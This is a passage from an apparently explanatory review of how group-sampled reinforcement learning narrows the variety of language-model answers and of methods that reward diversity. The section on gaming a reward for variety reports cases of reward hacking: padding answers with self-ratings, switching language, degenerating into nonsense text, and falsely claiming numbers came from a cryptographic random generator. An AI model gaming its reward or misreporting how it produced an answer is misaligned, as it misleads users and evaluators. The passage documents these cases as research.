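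Retrieval increased diversity more for general topics and for topics connected with the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for most others. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, and retrieval added more diversity where the pages it found were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles for eight countries. For five of them, the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones, and the reverse was true for none. An English-speaking user who asks about an event in one of those five countries is therefore likely to get the version written for English readers.

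The study counts claims, most of which are not opinions, and it did not check whether they were true, so some of the diversity in both the search results and the model's answers may consist of errors. The baseline also favors search in one respect, because hardly anyone reads 40 pages. A person who opened only the first result might have met no more views there than in a chatbot's answer. Still, the comparison shows that the pages together contain a wider range of claims than a model's answers do, even when people phrase their requests in 200 different ways.

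### Whether switching assistants restores variety

If each assistant tended to give a different answer, the public as a whole could still encounter several views, but the benefit would depend on how evenly people were spread across the assistants. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the browsing of 226 American Chrome users from May 2025. ChatGPT accounted for 60% of these users' language model use and Gemini for 20%, so most people would have encountered the usual answers of one or two companies' models.

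Different models may also favour the same answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. The average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, averaged 0.81. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

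Schaeffer and colleagues object that these numbers lack a proper point of comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is only 0.1–0.2. Any two relevant answers to the same prompt would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues took answers from 43 of the original models and looked at pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70–0.72. An average of 0.71 between two assistants may therefore mean only that both addressed the question.

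Some excess similarity remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original experiments. The re-analysis also labelled what each answer compared time to, which is easier to interpret than an embedding. In the original data, 90% of 2,150 answers from the 43 models compared time to a river. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 more recent models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% did. A user who disliked the river metaphor and switched to another assistant would most likely get the same metaphor.

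Answers about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers to the same prompts, so it is unclear how much more the models concentrate on one image than people would. Pooling the models' answers added some variety. Over the twelve topics, a single model's answers spread over about 17 effective directions in embedding space, while all 15 models' answers together spread over about 44. Part of that increase comes from sample size, because the pool contained 750 answers per topic and each model contributed only 50.

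### Writing and brainstorming with a model

Model-written text also reaches people who never use a chatbot, because users pass it on in their own essays, stories and proposals. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, 293 people wrote short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. The ideas made individual stories more creative but also more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He's *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024) reports a similar loss of diversity in essays people wrote with a model.

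Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled the experiments available by May 2025. People with AI help produced more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. The pooled effect on diversity was −0.86 standard deviations, which is large. That estimate rests on six comparisons from four papers, with 1,017 participants, and two of the comparisons come from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. One of the other papers appears to compare human stories with stories written entirely by models, which would not test whether AI help makes people's work more alike.

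Ideas taken straight from a model are less varied too. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human and AI-generated ideas in five datasets, including one with 1,781 human responses and 1,710 from GPT-4. In every dataset, the AI ideas were more similar to each other than the human ideas were. In the pooled analysis, their average cosine similarity was 0.09 higher (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are several generations old.

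Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the 45 people who had no access. The others had it write much of the text, and their essays formed a separate cluster on a map of embeddings. The proportion of these essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote alone. These heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

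People were randomly assigned to a group, but they chose whether to be heavy users. Those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to hand over the writing, and they would also have been more likely to write a neutral essay on their own. Comparing the full groups of 55 and 45 would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure covers only the heavy users. A neutral essay may also set out both sides, so someone who reads one could meet more views than before, even though someone who reads twenty would find fewer people willing to defend a position.

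A second experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues does not depend on who chose to use the model. It used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models changed the essays more than the students had and moved them in the same direction, while the students' small changes went in different directions.

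This happened even when models were told only to correct grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. An Anthropic model's grammar edit changed this to a claim that the country was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently enough to gain the advantages. According to the researchers, the edits generally moved essays towards support for the cars. They based that conclusion on reading examples, so it is less certain than the measured shift in embeddings.

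They also examined reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2026, using 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and another that a detection program classified as AI-generated. The AI reviews gave less weight to clarity and significance and scored papers about a point higher. If many reviewers rely on similar models, authors will meet a narrower set of standards, even when different people submit the reviews.

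### Looking up a debated topic

People read chatbot answers more often than they write essays with chatbots, and experiments on this use have had conflicting results. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) assigned 194 people to research one of four topics, such as whether to ban bottled water, with either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research. Chatbot users added 2.77 new arguments on average and search users 2.58, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups explained their positions equally well, although chatbot users spent about two and a half minutes longer on the task. About two-thirds of each group did not change their attitude.

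This is reassuring for an individual user. However, the topics were familiar, and the researchers designed the study to detect moderate differences, so it could have missed a small one. They also counted how many arguments each person learned but didn't check whether different people learned the same ones. If every chatbot user had learned the same three arguments and each search user a different three, the two groups would have scored the same.

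*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports results less favourable to chatbots. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, people learned about a topic from an AI summary or ordinary search results and then wrote advice on it. Those who had used AI wrote sparser and less original advice, even when both sources contained the same core facts. The researchers, Melumad and Yun, therefore attribute the difference to how people learn from a ready-made summary, so a more diverse model might not remove it.

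So far, many people use chatbots alongside search. Gholami and colleagues also analysed American browsing records from 2019 to 2024 and found that people visited more distinct websites after they began using language models. In their 2025 sample, browsing sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine covered 20.8 sites on average, compared with 17.1 for search alone and about 6 for the rare sessions that used only a chatbot. But people may use both tools when they have a complicated question, in which case the question explains the extra sites. Visiting more sites also doesn't guarantee meeting more viewpoints, since many of the sites could be shops.

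### Different prompts, personalisation and balanced answers

In practice, prompts from 1,000 people would vary. One person might mention a disabled parent and another might ask about a particular street, and the answers may differ accordingly. Wright and colleagues allowed for some of this variation by using 200 request forms, and the models still scored below search. Schaeffer and colleagues tested rewording directly by asking for metaphors that were original, or that most language models would not produce. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites similar earlier work, in which collections of AI texts added new content more slowly than human collections even when researchers varied the prompts.

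Differences in what people already believe may affect the answers more than differences in wording. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people to write a search term for each of six topics. Depending on the topic, 9–34% of the terms leaned to one side, and they tended to lean towards what the person already thought, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

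This kind of variety can show a view mainly to people who already hold it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people already favour a full ban on cars and ask why it would be a good idea, and half of the answers they get make that case. Then 100 of them read it, along with 8 of the other 800 people, who still have a 1% chance of seeing it. The view now reaches 108 people instead of 10, but 100 of them already favoured the ban. Conversational search may strengthen this tendency. *ConSearcher* (2026) reports that, in an experiment by Sharma and colleagues on controversial topics, people who used such a system were more inclined to seek out information on their own side, and that a model biased towards the user's opinion could make this worse.

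Memory and personalisation could widen or narrow the range of perspectives users meet. An assistant that remembers a user's job or town may bring up considerations that other users never see, but one that remembers the user's politics may simply agree with them. Developers can also add variety on purpose. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people got story plots from deliberately varied AI personas. Their stories were no more alike than those of people who wrote alone, and were more varied when each person got only one plot. However, the study had less statistical power than Doshi and Hauser's, and ordinary personalisation, unlike these personas, isn't designed to make suggestions differ.

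Balanced answers would increase exposure more than any of these. If every answer sets out the case for a full ban before recommending something else, all 1,000 people read that case, even though the recommendation never changes. Some training methods now aim for such answers. Wright and colleagues' measure already credits them by counting every claim within an answer, and web search still scored higher than the models. If a model always lists the same four positions, its users also never see a fifth.

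Mentioning a view may not be enough either. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's answers to one-sided questions about caffeine, gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but people's beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of their assigned question, by about half a standard deviation on each of the last three topics. When the researchers altered a chatbot to give broader answers, its users became more willing to revise their beliefs. The space and emphasis an answer gives each side therefore matter, as well as the number of sides it includes.

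### What group-sampled training contributes

None of these studies isolates the effect of group-sampled reinforcement learning. Most of the writing and search experiments compared commercial models, which had gone through several stages of training, with a search engine or no help. Any of those stages could have caused the differences. Giving many people the same source of suggestions could also have caused them, since a hundred writers who consulted the same book would probably write more alike too.

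Padmakumar and He's experiment comes closest to separating the effects of the training stages. Essays became more alike when people wrote with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the GPT-3 base model. This suggests that post-training as a whole caused the narrowing, but it cannot show the effect of GRPO, because InstructGPT is older than GRPO and also went through supervised fine-tuning.

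Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination with other models' output as possible causes of the similarity between models, but don't determine which are responsible. The experiments by Fortier and colleagues suggest that pretraining accounts for some of it. However, when their base models described time, Llama used the image of a river most often, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 most often used a thief. In finished models from many developers, the river appeared in 90% of answers. Later training may have made the model families more similar, although the two studies used different prompts and models.

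Wright and colleagues found an upward trend in the diversity of models' claims, and GRPO appeared in 2024, in the middle of the period they studied. If any of the later models were trained with GRPO or a similar method, whatever else made their claims more diverse outweighed any narrowing it caused. To measure the effect on users, researchers could randomly assign people to write with the same model before or after GRPO training. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that lost most of its distinct answers under GRPO would be a good candidate, because any effect on people's writing should be visible there.

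### Knowledge collapse

The range of perspectives users meet could narrow further if models learn from text that earlier models wrote. Peterson (2025) uses the term "knowledge collapse" for the shrinking of the range of ideas people can reach as they increasingly get their knowledge through language models. Wright and colleagues, who adopt the term, found no such decline between 2022 and 2025, but they warn that retrieval would lose its advantage if model-written text came to dominate the pages it draws on.

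Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated the feedback loop with small models of about 125 million parameters. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled and divided again for the next round of training. After each of ten rounds, they tested how well the models predicted real text.

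A single model did best in the first few rounds because it had the most data, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of four models had the best average over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly and improved during training. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in every round slowed the decline, but using several models made a bigger difference. The single-model system collapsed more severely with a larger model of 350 million parameters.

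These results suggest that differences between models have value that testing any single model would not reveal. If assistants from different developers already give similar answers, having many of them may provide less protection than one would expect from their number. But Hodel and West created the differences by giving each model separate data, without using reinforcement learning. They also measured how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text, which a model can do well while rarely expressing a minority opinion.

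## Rewarding answers for differing from the rest of their group

GRPO scores each answer separately, even though the whole group is available when it computes the advantages. Several methods use the rest of the group to reward variety, so that a fifth answer making the same recommendation gets less credit than the only answer making a different one. These methods change the reward or the advantage but leave GRPO's update rule almost unchanged. They vary in which differences they reward and in how they avoid rewarding bad answers for being different.

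### How Darling scores a group

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* proposes Darling, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. After the model has written its group of $G$ answers, a classifier compares them in pairs and decides whether the two are equivalent in meaning. The program puts equivalent answers into one cluster and multiplies each answer's quality score $q_i$ by the share of the other answers that lie outside its cluster:

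$$r_i = q_i\times\frac{\text{answers outside the cluster of } i}{G-1}$$

It then subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose eight answers to the car question form clusters of five, two and one:

| Framing | Answers | Quality | Share of others that differ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phased ban | 5 | 7.1 | 3/7 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| Full ban | 2 | 7.0 | 6/7 | 6.0 | +1.7 |
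| No ban | 1 | 7.0 | 7/7 | 7.0 | +2.7 |

Plain GRPO would reinforce the five phased-ban answers here and suppress the other three. Darling reinforces the three and suppresses the five, because each phased-ban answer has four near-copies in the group, which lower its reward more than its quality lead of a tenth of a point raises it.

The bonus for a rare framing shrinks as that framing spreads. In a large group, the multiplier is one minus the framing's share of all answers, so any framing that becomes too common loses reward. With these quality scores and no KL penalty, the three framings would settle at about 34%, 33% and 33%. Plain GRPO does not reduce the reward for common answers, and the more common of two equally good answers tends to become even more common.

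All of this depends on the classifier, a small one that the researchers trained on 1,000 of NoveltyBench's labelled pairs. It agreed with the human label on 78 of 100 further pairs, and GPT-4o agreed on fewer. A group of eight contains 28 pairs, so at a 22% error rate the classifier would misjudge about six of them.

### Bad answers that earn a bonus for being rare

If the lone case against a ban were replaced with an off-topic history of trams that had a quality score of 3.5, no other answer would resemble it, so it would keep the full 3.5. The phased-ban answers would get only 3.0, although their quality scores are twice as high. The tram answer's reward would still be below the group's average of 3.8, so training would make it less likely, but would discourage it less strongly than the phased-ban answers. With a quality score of 4, the tram answer would have a positive advantage and training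 would reinforce it.

The risk is greatest when there are few good answers. If three framings of quality 7 share the probability equally, each earns about 4.7, and a digression of quality 3.5 earns less. But if a question has only one good answer, of quality 7, and one bad answer, of quality 3.5, the same arithmetic implies that the model settles into giving the bad answer in a third of all samples. This reward therefore suits a request for a story much better than a question about the largest Spanish-speaking country.

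Multiplication also makes the result depend on where zero falls on the quality scale. Reward models have no natural zero, because their training depends only on differences between answers' scores. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves plain GRPO's advantages unchanged, but under Darling the phased-ban answers would get 0.9 and the tram history −1.5, which reverses their order.

Other methods pay for variety only when an answer is good enough. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, adapted an earlier preference-training method into what they call Diversified GRPO. It passes the reward-model score $R_i$ through an S-shaped gate before multiplying it by a measure of diversity:

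$$Q_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{R_i-T}{\tau}\right)$$

The gate is close to 0 when quality is well below the threshold $T$ and close to 1 when it is well above, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it changes. With $T=5$ and $\tau=0.5$, the phased-ban answers in the car example would keep 98.5% of their diversity credit, and the tram history would keep less than 5%. Among answers well above the threshold, further gains in quality barely change the reward, so differences in reward come almost entirely from diversity.

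DivLM, a method that Solati Dehkordi and Lampos developed for short stories, adds a diversity bonus only if a story's quality score reaches a threshold. An LLM judge and some simple rules check whether the story follows the prompt, reaches an ending and contains no commentary about itself. The quality score is the fraction of these checks that the story passes, or −1 if the text is malformed. The threshold is two-thirds, and the bonus is at most 1. Stories below the threshold receive only their quality score, so they still gain from passing one more check.

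For contested questions, what the threshold measures matters more than how high it is. In the original car example, the judge gave one case against the ban a 4 and the tram history a 5, so no cut-off on the judge's marks could keep the first and exclude the second. Checks of competence could do so, because the case against the ban answers the question and the tram history doesn't. The rule would need care, though, because at a threshold of two-thirds, a complete and coherent digression would fail only the check on following the prompt and still receive the bonus.

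### Darling's results

After training with Darling, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.49 distinct answers out of ten on NoveltyBench, slightly more than the 5.28 it gave before training. After plain GRPO, it gave 2.08. On the 70-billion-parameter model, Darling raised the count from 2.95 to 4.26. Quality did not fall on most tests. The smaller and larger Darling models won 55.2% and 80.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, compared with 48.7% and 73.3% after plain GRPO, and scored 905 and 1,531 for creative writing on EQ-Bench, compared with 659 and 1,261. The exception was a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts, on which the smaller model's win rate was 31.1% with Darling and 33.9% with plain GRPO, a difference within the margin of error.

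The researchers also trained the smaller model with altered versions of the reward:

| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Quality only | No | 2.28 | 52.6% |
| Quality × new 4-grams | Yes | 2.79 | 48.5% |
| Quality × new 4-grams | No | 3.59 | 53.8% |
| Quality × clusters | Yes | 3.35 | 51.6% |
| Quality × clusters (Darling) | No | 5.49 | 55.2% |
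| Quality + clusters | Each part separately | 5.23 | 53.2% |

Adding the two signals worked nearly as well as multiplying them, and the difference between 5.49 and 5.23 may be chance because the researchers trained only one model per version. They had to put both signals on a common scale before adding them. Multiplying avoids that step and the need to choose a weight.

Removing the standard deviation mattered more. This change also improved the quality-only reward's AlpacaEval result by nearly four points, so it accounts for over half of Darling's gain over plain GRPO. It contributed little to diversity by itself, but with the cluster reward it raised the count from 3.35 to 5.49. The paper attributes this to noise in the quality scores, which the division magnifies. Another reason may be that when all eight answers differ, every multiplier is 1 and only small quality gaps remain. The division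 would turn those gaps into full-strength signals, so such a group would push the model towards the answers the judge scores highest as hard as a group full of duplicates pushes it away from them.

Diverse Preference Optimization (2025), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, also combined quality with variety, but it used DPO instead of GRPO. From a set of sampled answers, it takes the most unusual of the good ones as the preferred answer and the least unusual as the rejected one. It learns from only these two answers, whereas Darling gives every answer in the set a reward. In the Darling paper's comparison, it kept 4.34 distinct answers on the smaller model, but its AlpacaEval win rate of 43.5% was below plain GRPO's. Another method in the comparison raised the reward of answers that the model gave a low probability, and it kept 3.53 distinct answers. This may have helped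 less than comparing meanings because an answer can be improbable merely for its odd wording.

### What counts as different

The simplest alternative counts how often each option appears. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, call their method Group-Aware Policy Optimization (GAPO). It needs a list of $L$ valid answers. If a share $f_i$ of the valid answers in the group give the same item as answer $i$, the reward is

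$$r_i=1-\left(f_i-\frac{1}{L}\right)$$

and an answer that is not on the list gets −1. For the car question with three listed positions, the clusters of five, two and one would earn 0.71, 1.08 and 1.21. A valid answer always earns at least $1/L$, so rarity can never rescue an invalid one. But all valid answers count as equally good, and Anschel and colleagues note that this makes the reward hard to use where quality varies.

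They trained Qwen models to pick one item from lists of 4 to 12, and the models' answers to other requests also became more varied. Asked 500 times to name a city, a celebrity or another member of an open category, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24. Across eight short writing tasks, average embedding distance rose from 0.20 to 0.41, although for poems it rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. The gains look smaller in the printed samples. Before training, all ten jokes were the one about atoms making up everything. Afterwards, five still were, and the other five used four equally familiar jokes. The haikus were no longer about cherry blossom, but most were about autumn leaves.

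When nobody can list the valid answers, researchers often turn to embeddings. Diversified GRPO uses an answer's average cosine distance from the others in its group. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, ask instead how much the diversity of the whole set would fall if one answer were missing. For each answer $j$ in a set $S$, let $m_j$ be its average similarity to the others. The set's diversity $D(S)$ is the average of $-\log(1+m_j)$, and answer $i$ earns

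$$s_i=D(S)-D(S\text{ without }i)$$

The program adds $\lambda s_i$ to the ordinary advantage, where $\lambda$ is a weight the developer chooses. Li and colleagues prove that an answer's credit always falls when it becomes more similar to any other answer in the set.

In the earlier example with clusters of five, two and one, a similarity of 0.9 between answers that recommend the same thing and 0.7 between the rest gives credits of −0.007 for each phased-ban answer, +0.009 for each full-ban answer and +0.015 for the case against any ban. If the phased-ban answers have quality scores of 7.1 and the others 7.0, their ordinary GRPO advantages are +0.77 and −1.29, so $\lambda$ would have to be nearly 100 for the lone answer to match a phased-ban answer. If all eight answers had tied on quality, the ordinary advantages would be zero and any positive $\lambda$ would favour the rare answers. Ties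 are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, as in all of the SetPO experiments. On an arithmetic puzzle, the number of problems for which the model found at least two different correct solutions rose from 351 to 415. The experiments did not test the harder setting of a reward model that hardly ever produces ties.

Cao and colleagues applied an embedding reward to role-play, a judged task. Their method, PPR-GDE, compares answers in pairs and adds a bonus for distance from the average embedding of a subgroup. The bonus runs from 0 for the most central answer to 1 for the most distant, and it is zero for every answer when the answers hardly differ. The resulting models had 2.0 to 3.0 clusters of answers, compared with 1.4 to 2.4 after plain GRPO and 3.3 to 4.1 before training, so the method reduced the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. It is limited on subjective questions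 because the program discards pairs on which the judge's preference changes with the order of the answers. An unusual answer that the judge finds exactly as good as a common one therefore earns nothing for being unusual.

DivLM rewards variation in specified properties instead of using distances. An LLM judge assigns each story one of nine genres, three styles and three tones, and a story gets a higher reward the closer its category's share of the group is to an even split. If eight of ten stories are mainly descriptive, one relies on dialogue and one on action, each descriptive story gets 0.33 for style and the other two get 0.67 each. A separate term rewards names that other stories don't use. It falls steeply as more stories share a name, so a story whose only name also appears in a third of the other stories gets 0.13 out of 1.

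After this training, ten stories by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 38% of the genres instead of 21%, 83% of the tones instead of 60%, and 80% of the styles instead of 54%. The share of stories with a proper ending rose from 73% to 98.5%. Rewarding embedding distance in the same recipe lowered the score for evenly spread styles to 0.24, below the original model's 0.29 and the 0.55 reached just before reinforcement learning. The stories moved apart in the embedding space but became more uniform in style. When a single number measures difference, training can increase whichever kind of difference is easiest to produce.

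| Method | What counts as different | How it enters the reward | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darling | Clusters from a classifier | Multiplies quality | Chat, creative writing, mathematics |
| GAPO | Items on a list | Replaces quality, with −1 for invalid answers | Lists, naming tasks, short creative pieces |
| SetPO | Embedding similarity | Added to the advantage | Mathematics, arithmetic puzzles |
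| PPR-GDE | Distance from the average embedding | Added to a pairwise preference | Role-play |
| Diversified GRPO | Average embedding distance | Multiplies gated quality | Open-ended prompts |
| DivLM | Genre, style, tone and names | Added above a quality threshold | Short stories |

### How models game a reward for variety

A model can raise its diversity score without offering anything a reader would value. In the Darling paper's mathematics experiments, a model rewarded for word sequences that appeared in no other answer solved the problem and then kept writing. In one printed example, it added a comment on which step had felt uncertain, a list of lessons and a rating of its own performance. Other answers switched to a different language. Average accuracy on the first attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 26.9% with Darling's clusters of solution methods.

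The problem remains when the bonus compares the answers' meanings. When Cao and colleagues kept their embedding bonus but replaced the pairwise judge with numerical scores, the number of clusters rose to 7.67, more than twice the untrained model's. The mark for matching the character's style fell from 4.99 to 4.22, and the mark for knowledge of the character fell from 4.93 to 4.32. They conclude that the bonus had come to dominate the training.

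Darling's own samples contain a milder version of this. Before training with Darling, the 70-billion-parameter model answered 53 every time it was asked to pick a number from 1 to 100. Afterward it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, which is an improvement, but three of the four answers also claimed that the number came from a cryptographic random-number generator. When a user asked for the name of one wallet shop without the reasoning, every answer added product details. The quality score may have encouraged this padding as much as the diversity term did, and four samples per prompt are too few to separate the two effects.

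Rewarding diverse output failed most completely in conversations between models. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk to one another for 200 to 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The models' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it began. The researchers tried thirteen remedies, including higher temperatures, different personas, mixtures of models, and training the model with GRPO and a reward for diverse output.

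That training was the only remedy that significantly increased the distance between separate conversations. The transcripts showed that the distance grew because each conversation had degenerated into repetitive, often nonsensical text that differed from one conversation to the next. The range of meaning within a single conversation did not reliably grow. This test is much harsher than answering one prompt because the models respond to their own output for hundreds of rounds, so the result does not show that Darling or DivLM would fail in ordinary use. But average embedding distance can rise significantly while the text becomes worthless, so researchers need to read samples as well as report the score.

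Some methods include safeguards against loopholes their designers anticipated. A model could weaken DivLM's penalty for repeated names by adding dozens of new ones, so the formula gives no credit for names beyond the number a story normally contains. A length penalty keeps the stories from getting shorter.

### The case for training a separate prompt-writer

Albalak and colleagues object to rewarding varied answers at all. They argue that reinforcement makes a successful answer more likely to recur, and an answer that recurs is no longer new, a problem they call the creative paradox. They instead train a separate model to write a short piece of advice, or primer, for each prompt. A second model, which they leave unchanged, then answers the prompt using the primer. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression, one primer suggested focusing on a single object that should not exist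 in that era.

GRPO trains the primer-writer on groups of eight primers, with eight answers to each. A primer gets a higher reward if its answers are good, differ from one another, differ from the answers to other primers and are far from what the model would have written unaided. Albalak and colleagues call this last property deviation. They also trained Qwen3-8B directly with Diversified GRPO and with Darling, and ran all three methods with and without a deviation reward. The table counts the distinct creative answers among 64 answers to each of 100 NoveltyBench prompts. An answer is creative if it passes thresholds for both quality and deviation.

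| Method | Deviation reward | Distinct answers | Distinct creative answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 18.1 | | 90.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | No | 37.1 | 6.0 | 87.5 |
| Darling | No | 20.5 | 1.8 | 93.6 |
| Creative Priming | No | 39.5 | 16.1 | 88.2 |
| Diversified GRPO | Yes | 33.4 | 7.6 | 77.3 |
| Darling | Yes | 28.1 | 16.4 | 88.4 |
| Creative Priming | Yes | 45.3 | 22.8 | 85.7 |

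With the deviation reward, priming produced 22.8 creative answers per prompt, Darling 16.4 and Diversified GRPO 7.6. The comparison favors priming in one respect, because Darling in its original form is not designed to depart from the starting model. Its count of 1.8 creative answers is therefore a poor measure of whether it works as intended. Its number of distinct answers rose from 18.1 to 20.5, with the highest quality in the table. This agrees with the earlier result on the small Llama model, where Darling preserved the existing variety but hardly added to it.

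The primers also worked on models that were not used in the training. With 64 samples per prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2.8 distinct answers without primers and 28.5 with them, and its quality score rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Part of the effect comes from changing the prompt 64 times, but an untrained primer-writer raised Qwen3-8B's count only from 18.1 to 20.0, so most of the gain comes from the training. Priming requires an extra generation step for every answer, and it can draw out only what the answering model can already write.

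The evidence for the paradox is weaker than the evidence for the method. Albalak and colleagues trained Diversified GRPO on groups of up to 64 answers and found that creativity peaked at 32 and then declined, staying below the level reached with priming. They predicted this pattern, but it would also be expected if the model were exploiting an imperfect distance measure, and quality did fall to 69.1 in the largest groups. A reward that compares answers within the group is also self-limiting, since a successful answer earns less as it becomes more common. Priming does not inherently prevent repetition either. A primer-writer could keep giving the same advice, so the reward includes two terms to prevent this.

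The objection is weaker for contested questions. The case against a car ban is worth keeping because many people hold that view, even if it isn't new. A reward for departing from the model's usual answers could even favour eccentric proposals over this familiar argument, which the model already gives occasionally.

### Whether any of this widens the range of viewpoints

The experiments described here cover chat, stories, role-play, lists and mathematics. None reports which positions a model takes on contested political or moral questions before and after training, so it remains untested whether these methods widen the range of viewpoints, as opposed to topics, plots or wording.

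These definitions of difference may not capture differences in what answers recommend. Under the NoveltyBench rule that Darling's classifier learned, two arguments for a phased ban may count as different if one exempts deliveries and the other exempts residents. The Darling paper treats two recommendations of the same wallet brand as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. A model could therefore fill a group with answers that count as different but all recommend a phased ban. Embedding distance has a different weakness, because a history of trams may well be further from the arguments for and against a ban than those arguments are from each other.

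The methods with explicit categories would be easier to adapt. A judge could label each answer's position as DivLM's judge labels its genre, or a developer could supply the list of positions that GAPO requires. But both rewards favor equal shares. Applied to the car question, they would give each of three positions a third of the answers, regardless of the evidence or public support for it. Splitting one position into two variants would raise its share from a third to a half. Few people would mind whether mystery and romance stories appear equally often, but people disagree about which positions on a political question should be listed and what share each should get.

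All these rewards also depend on differences between answers, so they can discourage answers that each cover several views. If the model wrote eight balanced surveys of the same positions, the classifier would put them in one cluster and Darling would give each a reward of zero. If one answer in the group were one-sided instead, it would receive the whole bonus. Training might then replace balanced surveys with one-sided answers, so that each reader sees only one view, chosen by chance.

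Finally, a group reward can act only on answers the model samples. A view that appears in 2% of answers is missing from most groups of eight, however large its bonus. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found a similar limit with stories. When they applied DivLM's reward directly to the finished assistant, its average diversity score rose by 18%. When they first trained the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction and restored only part of its assistant training, the score rose by 87%. The fiction had widened the range of what the model wrote before they applied the reward.

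## Changing what training aims at, including a range of viewpoints

A reward for differing from the rest of the group discourages repetition but does not specify what mix of answers the model should give. Other methods change the objective so that a model that gives varied answers scores best. Some of these spread probability over all good answers, and others train directly for a range of viewpoints.

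To compare them, suppose the model can give only three answers to the car question. Before reinforcement learning, it recommends a phased ban 60% of the time, makes a competent case against any ban 20% of the time, and recounts the history of trams 20% of the time. The judge's marks, divided by ten, are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. Under the standard objective with $\beta=0.04$, the best policy recommends a phased ban 97.3% of the time, opposes any ban 2.7% of the time and almost never mentions trams. These figures and the ones below describe the optimum of each objective, not the result of a particular GRPO run.

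### A stronger KL penalty or an entropy bonus

The simplest remedy is to raise $\beta$. At $\beta=0.4$, the case against any ban recovers to 19% of answers, but the tram history also reappears, in 9%. The average mark is 6.5, compared with 7.0 at the lower $\beta$ and 6.0 before training, so the stronger penalty loses about half of the improvement. Dierking and colleagues reject this remedy because weaker optimisation also weakens the effects that developers want from post-training.

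An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly. Juneja and colleagues show how entropy, written $H(\pi)$, relates to the KL penalty:

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

The KL penalty therefore already contains an entropy bonus and a term that favours whatever the reference model often writes. With the entropy bonus alone, at a weight of 0.04, the case against any ban would make up 7.6% of answers, because its rarity under the reference model would no longer lower its probability. However, nothing would then keep the model's text fluent. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that small differences in reward would still become exponential differences in probability.

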